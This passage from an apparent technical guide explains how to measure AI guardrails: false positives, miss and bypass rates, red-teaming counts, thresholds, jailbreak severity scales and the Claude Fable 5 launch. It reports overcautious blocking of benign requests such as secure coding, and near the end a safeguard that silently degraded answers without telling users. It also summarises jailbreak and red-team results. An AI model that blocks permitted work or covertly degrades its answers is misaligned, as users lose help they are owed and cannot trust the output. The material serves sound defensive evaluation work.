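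That difference between models can make old labels misleading. Suppose an update raises the guardrail's true precision from 31% to 35%, and the remaining mistakes are easier to spot, so the grader's specificity rises from 80% to 90%. The grader now labels 38% of fires harmful. If the operator still uses the old specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 26%, so the improvement looks like a decline. Fiedler found a similar reversal in the biology data, where a comparison that used one set of labels for two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. To avoid this, operators can label some fires from each version and compare the J values before pooling the labels. Even if the J values look alike, a small difference between them could still mislead when the two versions have similar precision.

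Testing precision every week makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine prediction-powered inference with bounds that hold at every check at once. Each period, the operator adds a small batch of human labels and a large batch of labels from an automated grader. The alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the average error rate since launch rises above the upper bound on the original rate, plus a tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit that the operator chooses. However, after a year of good weeks, a sudden rise in mistakes would take a while to move the average, so the operator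 should also look at recent weeks on their own.

### Over-blocking on harmless prompts

Before launch, a team has no fires to review and may have to test with prompts it knows are harmless. The results depend heavily on the prompts and the settings. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 1,000 benign prompts and 123 jailbreaks to three unnamed cloud platforms. The benign prompts were mostly encyclopedia questions, maths problems, image descriptions and Python code to review, and some used words like "kill" innocently. Every filter was on its strictest setting. The tests ended before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may behave differently now.

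| Platform | Benign prompts blocked at the input (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked at the input (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Output filters rarely fired on the answers to harmless prompts, presumably because those answers are rarely harmful.

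Platform 3 blocked 131 of 1,000 prompts, or 13.1%, although one line of Unit 42's report gives the rate as 14.0% and Bhavsar repeats the 14%. Of the 131 blocked prompts, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews, so Bhavsar is wrong to say that most were code reviews. Platform 1 blocked one prompt in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, so the test can't show that its rate is below the example guardrail's 0.2%.

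Pal and colleagues' results at Uber come closer to production because they used benign requests that reflected real traffic to one of the company's agents. The model they chose blocked at most 1% of these requests. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was faster and rejected many attacks, but it blocked between 33% and 51% of the benign requests, which made it unusable. On the team's synthetic benchmark, the deployed guardrail design blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages, compared with under 1% in production. The benchmark contains many deliberately awkward cases, so a higher rate is expected, but an operator relying on the benchmark alone would have overestimated the rate of mistaken blocks in production more than threefold.

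### Splitting the results by language, profession and topic

A low average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 1% of the example's harmless requests come from security engineers, whose everyday questions look like attacks, and the guardrail fires on 10% of those requests. That is 999 false positives a day, half of the total. The rate for everyone else is 0.1%, and the average is still 0.2%. If errors are independent, an engineer who sends 20 harmless requests a day has about an 88% chance of at least one wrongful block, compared with 2% for another user who sends the same number.

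Unit 42's counts are also uneven by topic. All six of Platform 2's false positives at the input were code reviews, so its 0.6% false positive rate is a poor guide to what programmers would experience. Reviewers should also compare languages, since a classifier trained mainly on English examples may misread harmless phrases in another language. They should read the original text, because a translation can lose the wording that triggered the guardrail. Comparing professions is harder because most services don't record them. Topic or account type can serve as a proxy, but a student and a virologist may ask the same question.

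Groups should be compared by false positive rate, because precision also depends on how much misuse each group contains. Two languages could both have a false positive rate of 0.2% and a recall of 90%. If 0.1% of requests are harmful in the first and 0.01% in the second, precision is 31% in the first and 4% in the second, even though the guardrail treats harmless users the same in both. Calculating the false positive rate requires the number of requests in each group as well as the number of fires, so the log has to record language and topic for requests that passed too.

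A random sample of 400 fires is also too small for this. A language with 2% of the fires would contribute about eight, and if four of them were wrong, the true share of mistakes in that language could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The operator can instead review, say, 100 fires from each group, and weight each group's precision by its share of all fires to get the overall precision. With 20 groups, one or two will probably look unusually bad by chance, so it is worth drawing a second sample from those groups before changing the guardrail.

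## Estimating what gets past the guardrail

A reviewer who opens a few of the requests that the example guardrail fired on will soon see a false positive. But a reviewer who read passed requests at random, one a minute, would need about four working weeks to find one of its 100 daily misses.

### Three rates that people call the bypass rate

People use "bypass rate" for at least three quantities, and a guardrail can do well on one and badly on another.

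| Quantity | What it divides | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful requests that passed ÷ all harmful requests in live traffic | Review live traffic |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that worked ÷ attacks in a fixed set | Run the set against the guardrail |
| Bypass rate | Attempts that worked ÷ attempts by people who adapt to the guardrail | Pay people to attack it |

Automated tests and human testers can give very different results. In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But when the company paid people to break the system, they found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain.

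The miss rate and the attack success rate are each measured over a fixed population. The miss rate covers all of the day's harmful requests, including those nobody finds, and a random sample of traffic will represent them. The attack success rate covers a fixed set of attacks, and the operator can run all of them.

Attempts by people who adapt have no such population, because each attempt depends on what happened to the one before. Suppose an attacker fails 49 times and gets through on the 50th try, a bypass rate of 2%. The attacker then posts the wording online, and others use it successfully 1,000 times. The rate is now 1,001 out of 1,050, or 95%, although the guardrail hasn't changed. The rate also depends on whether you count attempts or attackers. If every attacker gets through on the 50th try, the bypass rate is 2% per attempt and 100% per attacker.

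A bypass rate measures how often a particular group of people, with particular skills and incentives, got past one version of the guardrail in a limited time.

### Sampling the requests that passed

A random sample of 10,000 passed requests from the example service contains one miss on average. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing none is e^(−expected number). Here that is e^(−1), so 37% of such samples contain no misses.

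An empty sample still sets an upper limit. If the sample should have contained three misses, it would come up empty only 5% of the time, so the usual 95% bound is three divided by the sample size:

**upper bound on misses = 3 ÷ requests reviewed × requests that passed**

For 10,000 reviews, this gives about 300 misses a day. The guardrail catches 900 harmful requests, so its recall could be as low as 900 ÷ 1,200, or 75%. A team that checks 10,000 passed requests and finds nothing harmful may still have a guardrail that misses a quarter of the harmful traffic.

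Even if reviewers find one miss, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 556 misses a day, which puts recall anywhere between 62% and 99.7%. To find 40 misses this way, they would have to read about 400,000 requests. At a minute per request, that would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

If the guardrail produces a score, the operator can look where misses are more common. Suppose the band just below the threshold contains 1% of passed requests but 80 of the 100 misses. About one request in 125 in that band is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 among all passed requests.

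| Group | Requests a day | Misses a day | Reviews | Misses the reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,971 | 80 | 5,000 | About 40 |
| All other passed requests | 987,131 | 20 | 5,000 | Usually none |

Reviewers find about 40 misses in the band, which implies 80 a day, give or take about 25. This estimate is precise enough to show whether a new version of the guardrail has halved the misses in the band, and the 40 examples are useful for training the guardrail.

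The other 5,000 reviews find no misses 90% of the time, in which case the upper bound is about 592 misses a day among the low-scoring requests. With the other 80 misses included, recall would be 57%. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to find misses, but it leaves only half of the reviews for low-scoring requests, so this guarantee is weaker than the 75% from an empty random sample of 10,000.

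An operator who counted only the misses in the band would put recall at 92%, close to the true 90%. The estimate is close only because the example has few low-scoring misses. A service with capable attackers may have many more, because a successful disguise usually gives a harmful request a low score. If the example service also received 300 well-disguised harmful requests a day, all with low scores, reviewers would still find the same 80 near misses, but true recall would be 69%.

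Reviewers would miss some of those requests too. Cunningham and colleagues found harmful answers that nobody could interpret without the request that produced them, so reviewers need to see the whole conversation.

If a judge returns only a verdict, the operator has no score band to sample from. Some serving software exposes the probability the judge assigned to each verdict, and the operator can use that as a score.

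### Other ways to find misses

A larger, slower model can check the requests that passed the guardrail after the user has received an answer. If it flags 90% of the example's misses and 0.1% of the harmless requests that passed, it would flag about 1,087 requests over a full day's traffic, 90 of them misses. People would then find about one miss for every 12 flagged requests they read. Running the model on a random tenth of the traffic would cut the cost and still find about nine misses a day.

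The 90% is probably too high. The guardrail has already caught the obvious cases, so the judge's accuracy on a general test set is a poor guide to how well it handles the ones that are left. The two models may also miss the same kinds of requests, so people still need to read some of those that both let through.

Reviewers can also find misses by checking retries after a block. Suppose 200 runs of retries a day end with a request that passes, and reviewers find that the user got harmful help in 20 of them, or one in 10. If another 100 runs had a harmful aim and never got through, then 17% of the harmful runs (20 of 120) succeeded. This is the closest estimate of the bypass rate that ordinary logs allow, but it leaves out anyone who succeeded on the first try or practised from another account.

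Operators can also start from an incident they learn about elsewhere, such as through an abuse report or a customer's leaked data, then find the conversation behind it and check whether the guardrail fired. This can uncover misses that scored so low that no sampling plan would have reached them. It can't produce a recall figure, because a blocked request rarely leads to an incident. A guardrail with 99% recall and one with 50% could each have 12 known incidents, all of them misses. An operator who deletes conversations after 30 days also can't trace an incident that surfaces after 60.

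### Estimating the unseen misses with two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture, and it also works with two detectors that check the same traffic:

**harmful requests = (caught by the first × caught by the second) ÷ caught by both**

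Suppose the example guardrail catches 900 harmful requests, a second detector catches 800, and 720 of those requests are caught by both. The estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720, or 1,000 harmful requests, which matches the true total in the example. The guardrail caught 720 of the second detector's 800, so the guardrail's estimated recall is 90%.

People have to confirm that every item on either list is harmful, because the formula assumes it is. Both detectors also have to read the same text. If the guardrail blocks at the input, blocked prompts have no response, so the second detector should check prompts only.

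The formula also assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that a request the guardrail caught is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second detector. That is rarely true, since both find obvious requests easier. Suppose 800 of the harmful requests are plainly worded and 200 are disguised:

| | Total | Guardrail catches | Second detector catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
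| Plainly worded | 800 | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Disguised | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All harmful requests | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 780 |

The formula now gives 923 harmful requests instead of 1,000, so the guardrail's recall looks like 97.5%. The second detector caught 20 requests that the guardrail missed, and the operator concludes that about three more misses exist, when there are actually another 80.

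Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct values, 800 and 200. This works if reviewers can sort the confirmed requests into easy and hard ones and the detectors are nearly independent within each group. It can't account for requests that neither detector can recognise, because another 50 of those every day wouldn't change any of the counts in the table.

A second detector should repeat fewer of the first one's mistakes if it is a different type. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts to compare a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations, with separate classifiers that read the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. But they were still correlated, and all the detectors had learned from the same kind of training data, so the estimated number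 of misses is likely a minimum.

### Attack sets and benchmark rates

Before launch, most teams measure a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts. Pal and colleagues did this at Uber with synthetic messages to four imaginary agents, for banking, travel, Slack and office work. A guardrail that had only a general description of each agent wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. After the researchers gave it a list of permitted requests and refined the wording once, it wrongly approved 4.7%.

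Most of that improvement came from catching more off-topic requests, such as asking a banking assistant about flights. These made up about half of the 996 messages that the guardrail should have blocked, and the rest were attacks. Detection of off-topic requests rose from 57.3% to 93.5%, while detection of attacks rose from 92.6% to 97.0%. The guardrail missed about 202 fewer messages, of which about 180 were off-topic.

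The 4.7% therefore depends on the mix of attacks and off-topic messages. With the same detection rates, the miss rate would be 3.4% if nine in ten forbidden messages were attacks, and 6.2% if nine in ten were off-topic. The choice of attacks matters even more. In a separate test on one of Uber's production agents, the same model approved 15% of generic attacks, compared with 3% of the attacks in the benchmark. The researchers had also refined the list by studying the guardrail's errors on the benchmark, which tends to make the result look better, although they also report a check on held-out messages.

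Pal and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly allowed requests in production is below 2%. This doesn't show a further improvement on 4.7%, because live traffic contains different requests and they give no sample size. Showing that the miss rate is below 2% takes at least 150 harmful requests, even if a reviewer finds no misses among them. At the example's prevalence, the reviewer would have to read about 150,000 random requests to find that many. A team that quotes such a low figure should also state its denominator. The example guardrail misses 10% of harmful requests, but those misses are only 0.01% of the requests that passed.

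Public benchmarks differ in how many attempts they allow. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. On chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put this at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would raise those figures to 59% and 19%. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI reads, the tracker allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon on that test. The 2.3% and 5.7% are not directly comparable because they cover different threats and different numbers of attempts.

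These benchmarks test the model and its safeguards together, so they can't show how much the guardrail contributed. They are still useful as regression tests because they can reveal when a new version fails on attacks the old one stopped. They also catch weaknesses that ordinary safety tests miss. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings.

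A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is much weaker evidence. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. None of them worked as a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means that up to 0.3% of attacks assembled the same way might work, but this limit doesn't apply to attacks that someone designs after studying the model.

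The results for Grok 4.5, another model in the same test, show how much the attacker's skill matters. Random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, or about 6 per 100 attacks, while expert-guided attacks produced 385, or 77 per 100. FAR.AI drew both groups of attacks from the same published techniques.

### What red-teaming counts can show

Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four versions of Anthropic's guardrail against weapons misuse. Each tester tried to find one technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a technique as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got an answer that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the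 number of queries the testers sent.

This discovery rate measures how much searching it takes to find a weakness. It isn't a bypass rate, because each technique counts once, however many queries the tester used it for.

The older guardrail had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the final one had 1 in 198,000. Per query, that is a fall of 73%. With counts this small, though, luck plays a large part. For a count of 13, the 95% Poisson interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2, and for a count of 1 it runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by the number of queries gives these ranges:

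| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals for the old and final systems overlap across most of their length, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the difference is worth testing directly. If both systems were equally hard to break, and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 893,000 queries, the final system would have had at most one about 15% of the time. These counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the new system is "substantially more robust", as Anthropic's announcement says, though that may well be true. If testers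 had sent the final system as many queries as the old one and found three or four vulnerabilities, a result that good would have happened by luck only about 1% to 2% of the time.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the tests weren't identical. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes probably made testers more effective, in which case the final system is better than its rate suggests. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rate.

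The query count also excludes testers if the guardrail refused 5% or less of their queries. This rule was meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else, but it would also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely set off the guardrail.

Results can depend on who does the testing. No participant in the paid programme found a technique that got all eight answers out of the two-stage cascade at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. An operator who had seen only the programme's results would have thought the system much harder to break than it was.

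Some testers measure how long it takes to find a working jailbreak instead of the success rate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts eventually broke every system they tried. The success rate was therefore 100% for every system, but the time taken still showed which safeguards were stronger. For some models, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

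The rule of three also works for time. If testers spend 100 hours without getting through, the operator can say that similar testers would need at least about 33 hours per success, on average. This estimate applies only to similar testers, so a report should state their experience, tools and pay along with the hours.

### Scoring how serious a bypass is

In Uber's benchmark, a travel assistant that writes a poem and one that changes another customer's booking both break the policy. If the guardrail lets both through, each counts as one miss, so a falling miss rate could hide a rise in serious misses. Serious misses are also harder to measure. If 3 of the example's 100 daily misses are serious, a review that finds 40 misses has about a 30% chance of including no serious ones.

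A successful jailbreak may still give the attacker worse answers than an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two techniques that could evade their older guardrail. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other.

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

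| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts in the field |
| Breadth | It works only for a narrow task | The same technique works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

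Fable 5's developer rated all the jailbreaks reported up to then as minor, including the one that Amazon's researchers found. Developers have an obvious interest in rating jailbreaks as minor, which is a good reason to have a severity scale that outsiders can also apply.

A later draft from Anthropic turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, on which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the four scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, they record CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. They can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

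The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version in November 2026. This version scores four similar components from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Capability gain again matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can go. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

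Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so a company with a customer-service agent would need its own definitions. For a travel assistant, capability gain might measure how much harm a user could do with the response, from none if it is a poem to serious if it is someone else's itinerary. Breadth could be the number of customers whose data one technique exposes.

Severity scores also go out of date. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Scores can also rise, because a technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret becomes far easier to discover once someone posts it online. Each score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison,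 and an operator should rescore old cases before claiming that bypasses have become less serious.

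## Setting the threshold between false positives and missed harms

Moving a guardrail's threshold trades false positives against missed harms. On the example service, a stricter setting with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would catch 50 more harmful requests a day. It would also wrongly block 2,997 more harmless ones, about 60 for each extra harmful request caught.

### What each extra catch costs

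As the threshold falls, the guardrail blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Plainly harmful requests tend to get high scores, so the guardrail catches them at almost any setting. The remaining harmful requests get scores that many more harmless requests also get. The table shows five possible settings for the example guardrail. The "very strict" setting fires on the whole score band just below the current threshold, which contained 80 of the 100 daily misses.

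| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False positives | Extra false positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.08% | 800 | 799 | – |
| Current | 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 12 |
| Stricter | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 60 |
| Very strict | 98% | 1.19% | 980 | 11,889 | 230 |
| Block everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 49,000 |

The last column is the one to use when choosing a setting. At the stricter setting, the guardrail averages about five false positives per correct fire, but the last 50 correct fires add 60 false positives each.

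A threshold only decides where to cut the classifier's ranking. A better classifier improves the ranking, so it can reduce both errors. If retraining gave the example guardrail 95% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would miss 50 fewer harmful requests a day and wrongly block 999 fewer harmless ones.

Often the result is less clear. Suppose the retrained version has 87% recall and a false positive rate of 0.08%, so it makes fewer false positives than the current setting but misses more harmful requests. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have this effect, but at the same false positive rate the old classifier catches only 80% of harmful requests. The new one is therefore better, at least at that point. The operator needs the old classifier's results at several thresholds to distinguish a better classifier from a higher threshold.

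### Choosing by cost

One way to pick a threshold is to minimise the expected cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a miss. Firing on the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is cheaper when:

**p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss)**

The right threshold depends only on how bad a missed harm is relative to a false positive. If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the guardrail should fire on any request with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold will be harmless.

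| A miss is as bad as | Fire when the probability of harm exceeds | Cheapest setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false positives | 9.1% | Lenient |
| 30 false positives | 3.2% | Current |
| 100 false positives | 1.0% | Stricter |
| 1,000 false positives | 0.1% | Very strict |

The current setting is the best of the five if a miss is 12 to 60 times as bad as a false positive. An operator who can't give an exact ratio may still be able to tell whether it falls in that range.

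How much a false positive bothers users depends on what the system does after the guardrail fires. If falling back to a weaker model bothers a user a quarter as much as a refusal does, the stricter setting becomes worthwhile once a miss is as bad as 15 refusals instead of 60. This only works if the weaker model can't provide the harmful help itself.

The formula also assumes that every miss does the same amount of harm and that blocking a request prevents the harm. If an attacker rewords a blocked request and succeeds a minute later, the block only delayed the harm, so it was worth less than the full C_miss.

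### Calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, and many classifier scores aren't probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches how often requests with that score are harmful. For example, 2% of requests that score 0.02 should be harmful.

Scores often go wrong because of the mix of examples in training. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, while the example service gets 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. If that is the only difference, the operator can correct the scores using odds, where a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1:

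**live odds = score odds × (harmful ÷ harmless in live traffic) ÷ (harmful ÷ harmless in training)**

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and 9 × (1 ÷ 999) ÷ 1 is about 0.009, so a request with that score has only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false positives should set the threshold at about 0.91 on this classifier's scale. A threshold of 0.01, the probability from the cost rule, would make the classifier fire on far too many harmless requests.

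The correction assumes that live harmful requests look like the ones in training, and it needs an estimate of prevalence, so the operator should check it by reviewing requests with scores near the threshold. In the example, about 3,047 requests a day fall between the current and the stricter thresholds, and 50 of them (1.6%) are harmful. A review of 1,000 such requests would find about 16 harmful ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 26. This interval corresponds to between about 40 and 110 additional false positives for each additional harmful request caught. That range is narrow enough to rule out a ratio of 10 but too wide to distinguish 50 from 100.

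Calibration doesn't make a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it keeps every request in the same order by score, the available trade-offs between false positives and missed harms stay the same.

### Choosing by a false positive allowance

The other rule is to decide how many false positives users can tolerate, then catch as many harmful requests as possible within that limit. With a single score, this means lowering the threshold until false positives reach the limit. If the example operator accepts false positives on 0.2% of harmless requests, this rule gives the current threshold.

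This rule doesn't need calibrated scores or a cost assigned to each miss, but it also doesn't account for how much harm is getting through. If harmful requests on the example service rose tenfold, to 1% of traffic, the stricter setting would add about 6 false positives for each extra harmful request caught, instead of 60. The cost rule, with its costs unchanged, would then lower the threshold, while the allowance rule would leave it where it was.

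An allowance for false positives also implies a limit on how many false positives a miss is worth, even if nobody has discussed one. An operator who could choose any of the five settings and allows 0.2% is acting as if a miss were no worse than 60 false positives. Operators should work out that number and ask whether the people responsible for the service agree with it.

### Keeping the false alarm rate below a limit

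If an operator sets a threshold that 20 of 10,000 harmless test requests exceed, the measured false positive rate is 0.2%. The true rate will be higher about half the time, because another 10,000 requests would have given a slightly different threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold with a guarantee. The monitor reads a safety score as a model writes its output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. The method works the same way for a score that rises with harm.

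The operator needs labelled outputs that represent live traffic. The first guarantee, which comes from a method called conformal risk control, limits the average false alarm rate over repeated draws of the test data. With n harmless outputs, the operator chooses the threshold that catches the most while satisfying:

**(false alarms + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ allowed rate**

The second guarantee limits the false alarm rate in all but a chosen fraction of draws, such as 5%. It requires a stricter calculation, because the upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate must stay below the limit. For an allowance of 0.2%, the two methods permit these numbers of false alarms in the test data:

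| Harmless outputs tested | Rate stays below 0.2% on average | Rate stays below 0.2% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 199 | About 170 |

With 10,000 harmless test outputs, a threshold that meets the stronger guarantee uses only half the false-alarm allowance, so the guardrail will miss more harmful outputs. More test data lets the threshold use more of the allowance. The weaker guarantee needs at least about 500 harmless test outputs, and the stronger one about 1,500. With fewer, no threshold qualifies, even one that raises no false alarms in the test.

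The labelling can be quick when harm is rare. Reviewers can sort a little over 10,000 random requests by score and read from the most suspicious down until they reach the twentieth harmless one, then set the threshold just above its score. On the example service, they would read about 30 requests.

The limit also covers the whole output, however many times the monitor checks it. An operator could treat each agent session as one test item and allow false alarms in 1% of sessions, without having to guess whether errors at different steps are independent.

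In the experiments, the simple threshold kept false positives within the limits on maths problems and on two sets of harmful conversations, but how much it caught depended on the score. Schirmer and colleagues found that it caught nearly all harmful outputs on a dataset for which the classifier was specially trained. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier, it caught less than 80% on conversations from people trying to provoke an older model. On maths answers, at a false positive rate of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers when it used a dedicated checking model and about half when it used the writing model's own word probabilities. The limits in the maths test ran from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean almost 50,000 false positives a day on the example service.

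The guarantee depends on future traffic resembling the test data. Harmless requests may plausibly do so for a while, but a new product feature could change them. The paper also describes a corresponding limit on the miss rate, which needs labelled harmful outputs instead. Those are scarce, and attackers change their methods once a guardrail starts blocking them, so a guarantee about misses is likely to fail sooner than one about false positives.

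### When a miss could be catastrophic

Both rules are hard to apply when a miss might contribute to something like a biological attack. Suppose a false positive wastes 50 cents' worth of a user's time, and the worst outcome of a miss would do $10 billion of damage. If one miss in a million led to that outcome, the average miss would cost $10,000, the same as 20,000 false positives. If one in a billion did, it would cost $10, the same as 20 false positives.

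The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.005% in the first case and 4.8% in the second. On the example service, these correspond to the very strict setting and the current one, which differ by almost 10,000 false positives a day. Nobody has data that could settle whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Above a ratio of about 49,000, the best of the five settings under this rule is to block everything, so the operator is deciding whether to offer the service at all.

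The allowance rule always produces a threshold, but it doesn't account for how severe the missed harms are. At an allowance of 0.5%, the example guardrail lets 50 harmful requests a day through, whether they are for rude poems or for pathogens.

Limiting misses instead of false positives makes more sense for the worst harms, but the limit is hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that recall is at least 99% takes about 300 harmful requests with no misses.

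An operator can still narrow the disagreement. A separate classifier for the few catastrophic topics can have a very low threshold, while an ordinary threshold applies to everything else. Fallbacks make false positives less disruptive. Verified access for professionals also helps, because the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from someone the operator has checked. If a request from an average user has a 2% chance of being harmful, and harmful use is ten times rarer among verified users, the chance falls to about 0.2% for a verified user.

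### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to make this choice publicly on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and expected fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

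For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the policy behind the classifiers, which sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
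| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The blocks in the last two rows come from the safety margin. According to Anthropic, this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to pass.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, and dangerous work in biology can look like ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A fallback was also much less annoying than a refusal. Finally, the company argued that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

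The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may move only the requests closest to the boundary across it, and with a wide margin those are mostly harmless.

Users soon complained. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche said that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so that block was a false positive even under its own policy.

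*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the biology question "What is protein?" caused a fallback the day after launch. The same question got a normal answer soon afterward. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards.

Such complaints show that an average over all sessions was a poor description of what biologists and security researchers would experience. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* presents them as evidence that the actual rate differed from the promised 5%, but they don't establish that. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and every one of those sessions had a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to the average.

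### The hidden safeguard

A fourth safeguard, which caused the biggest outcry, covered requests about building frontier language models. Instead of sending these requests to another model, it made Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), which would be 300 requests a day on the example service.

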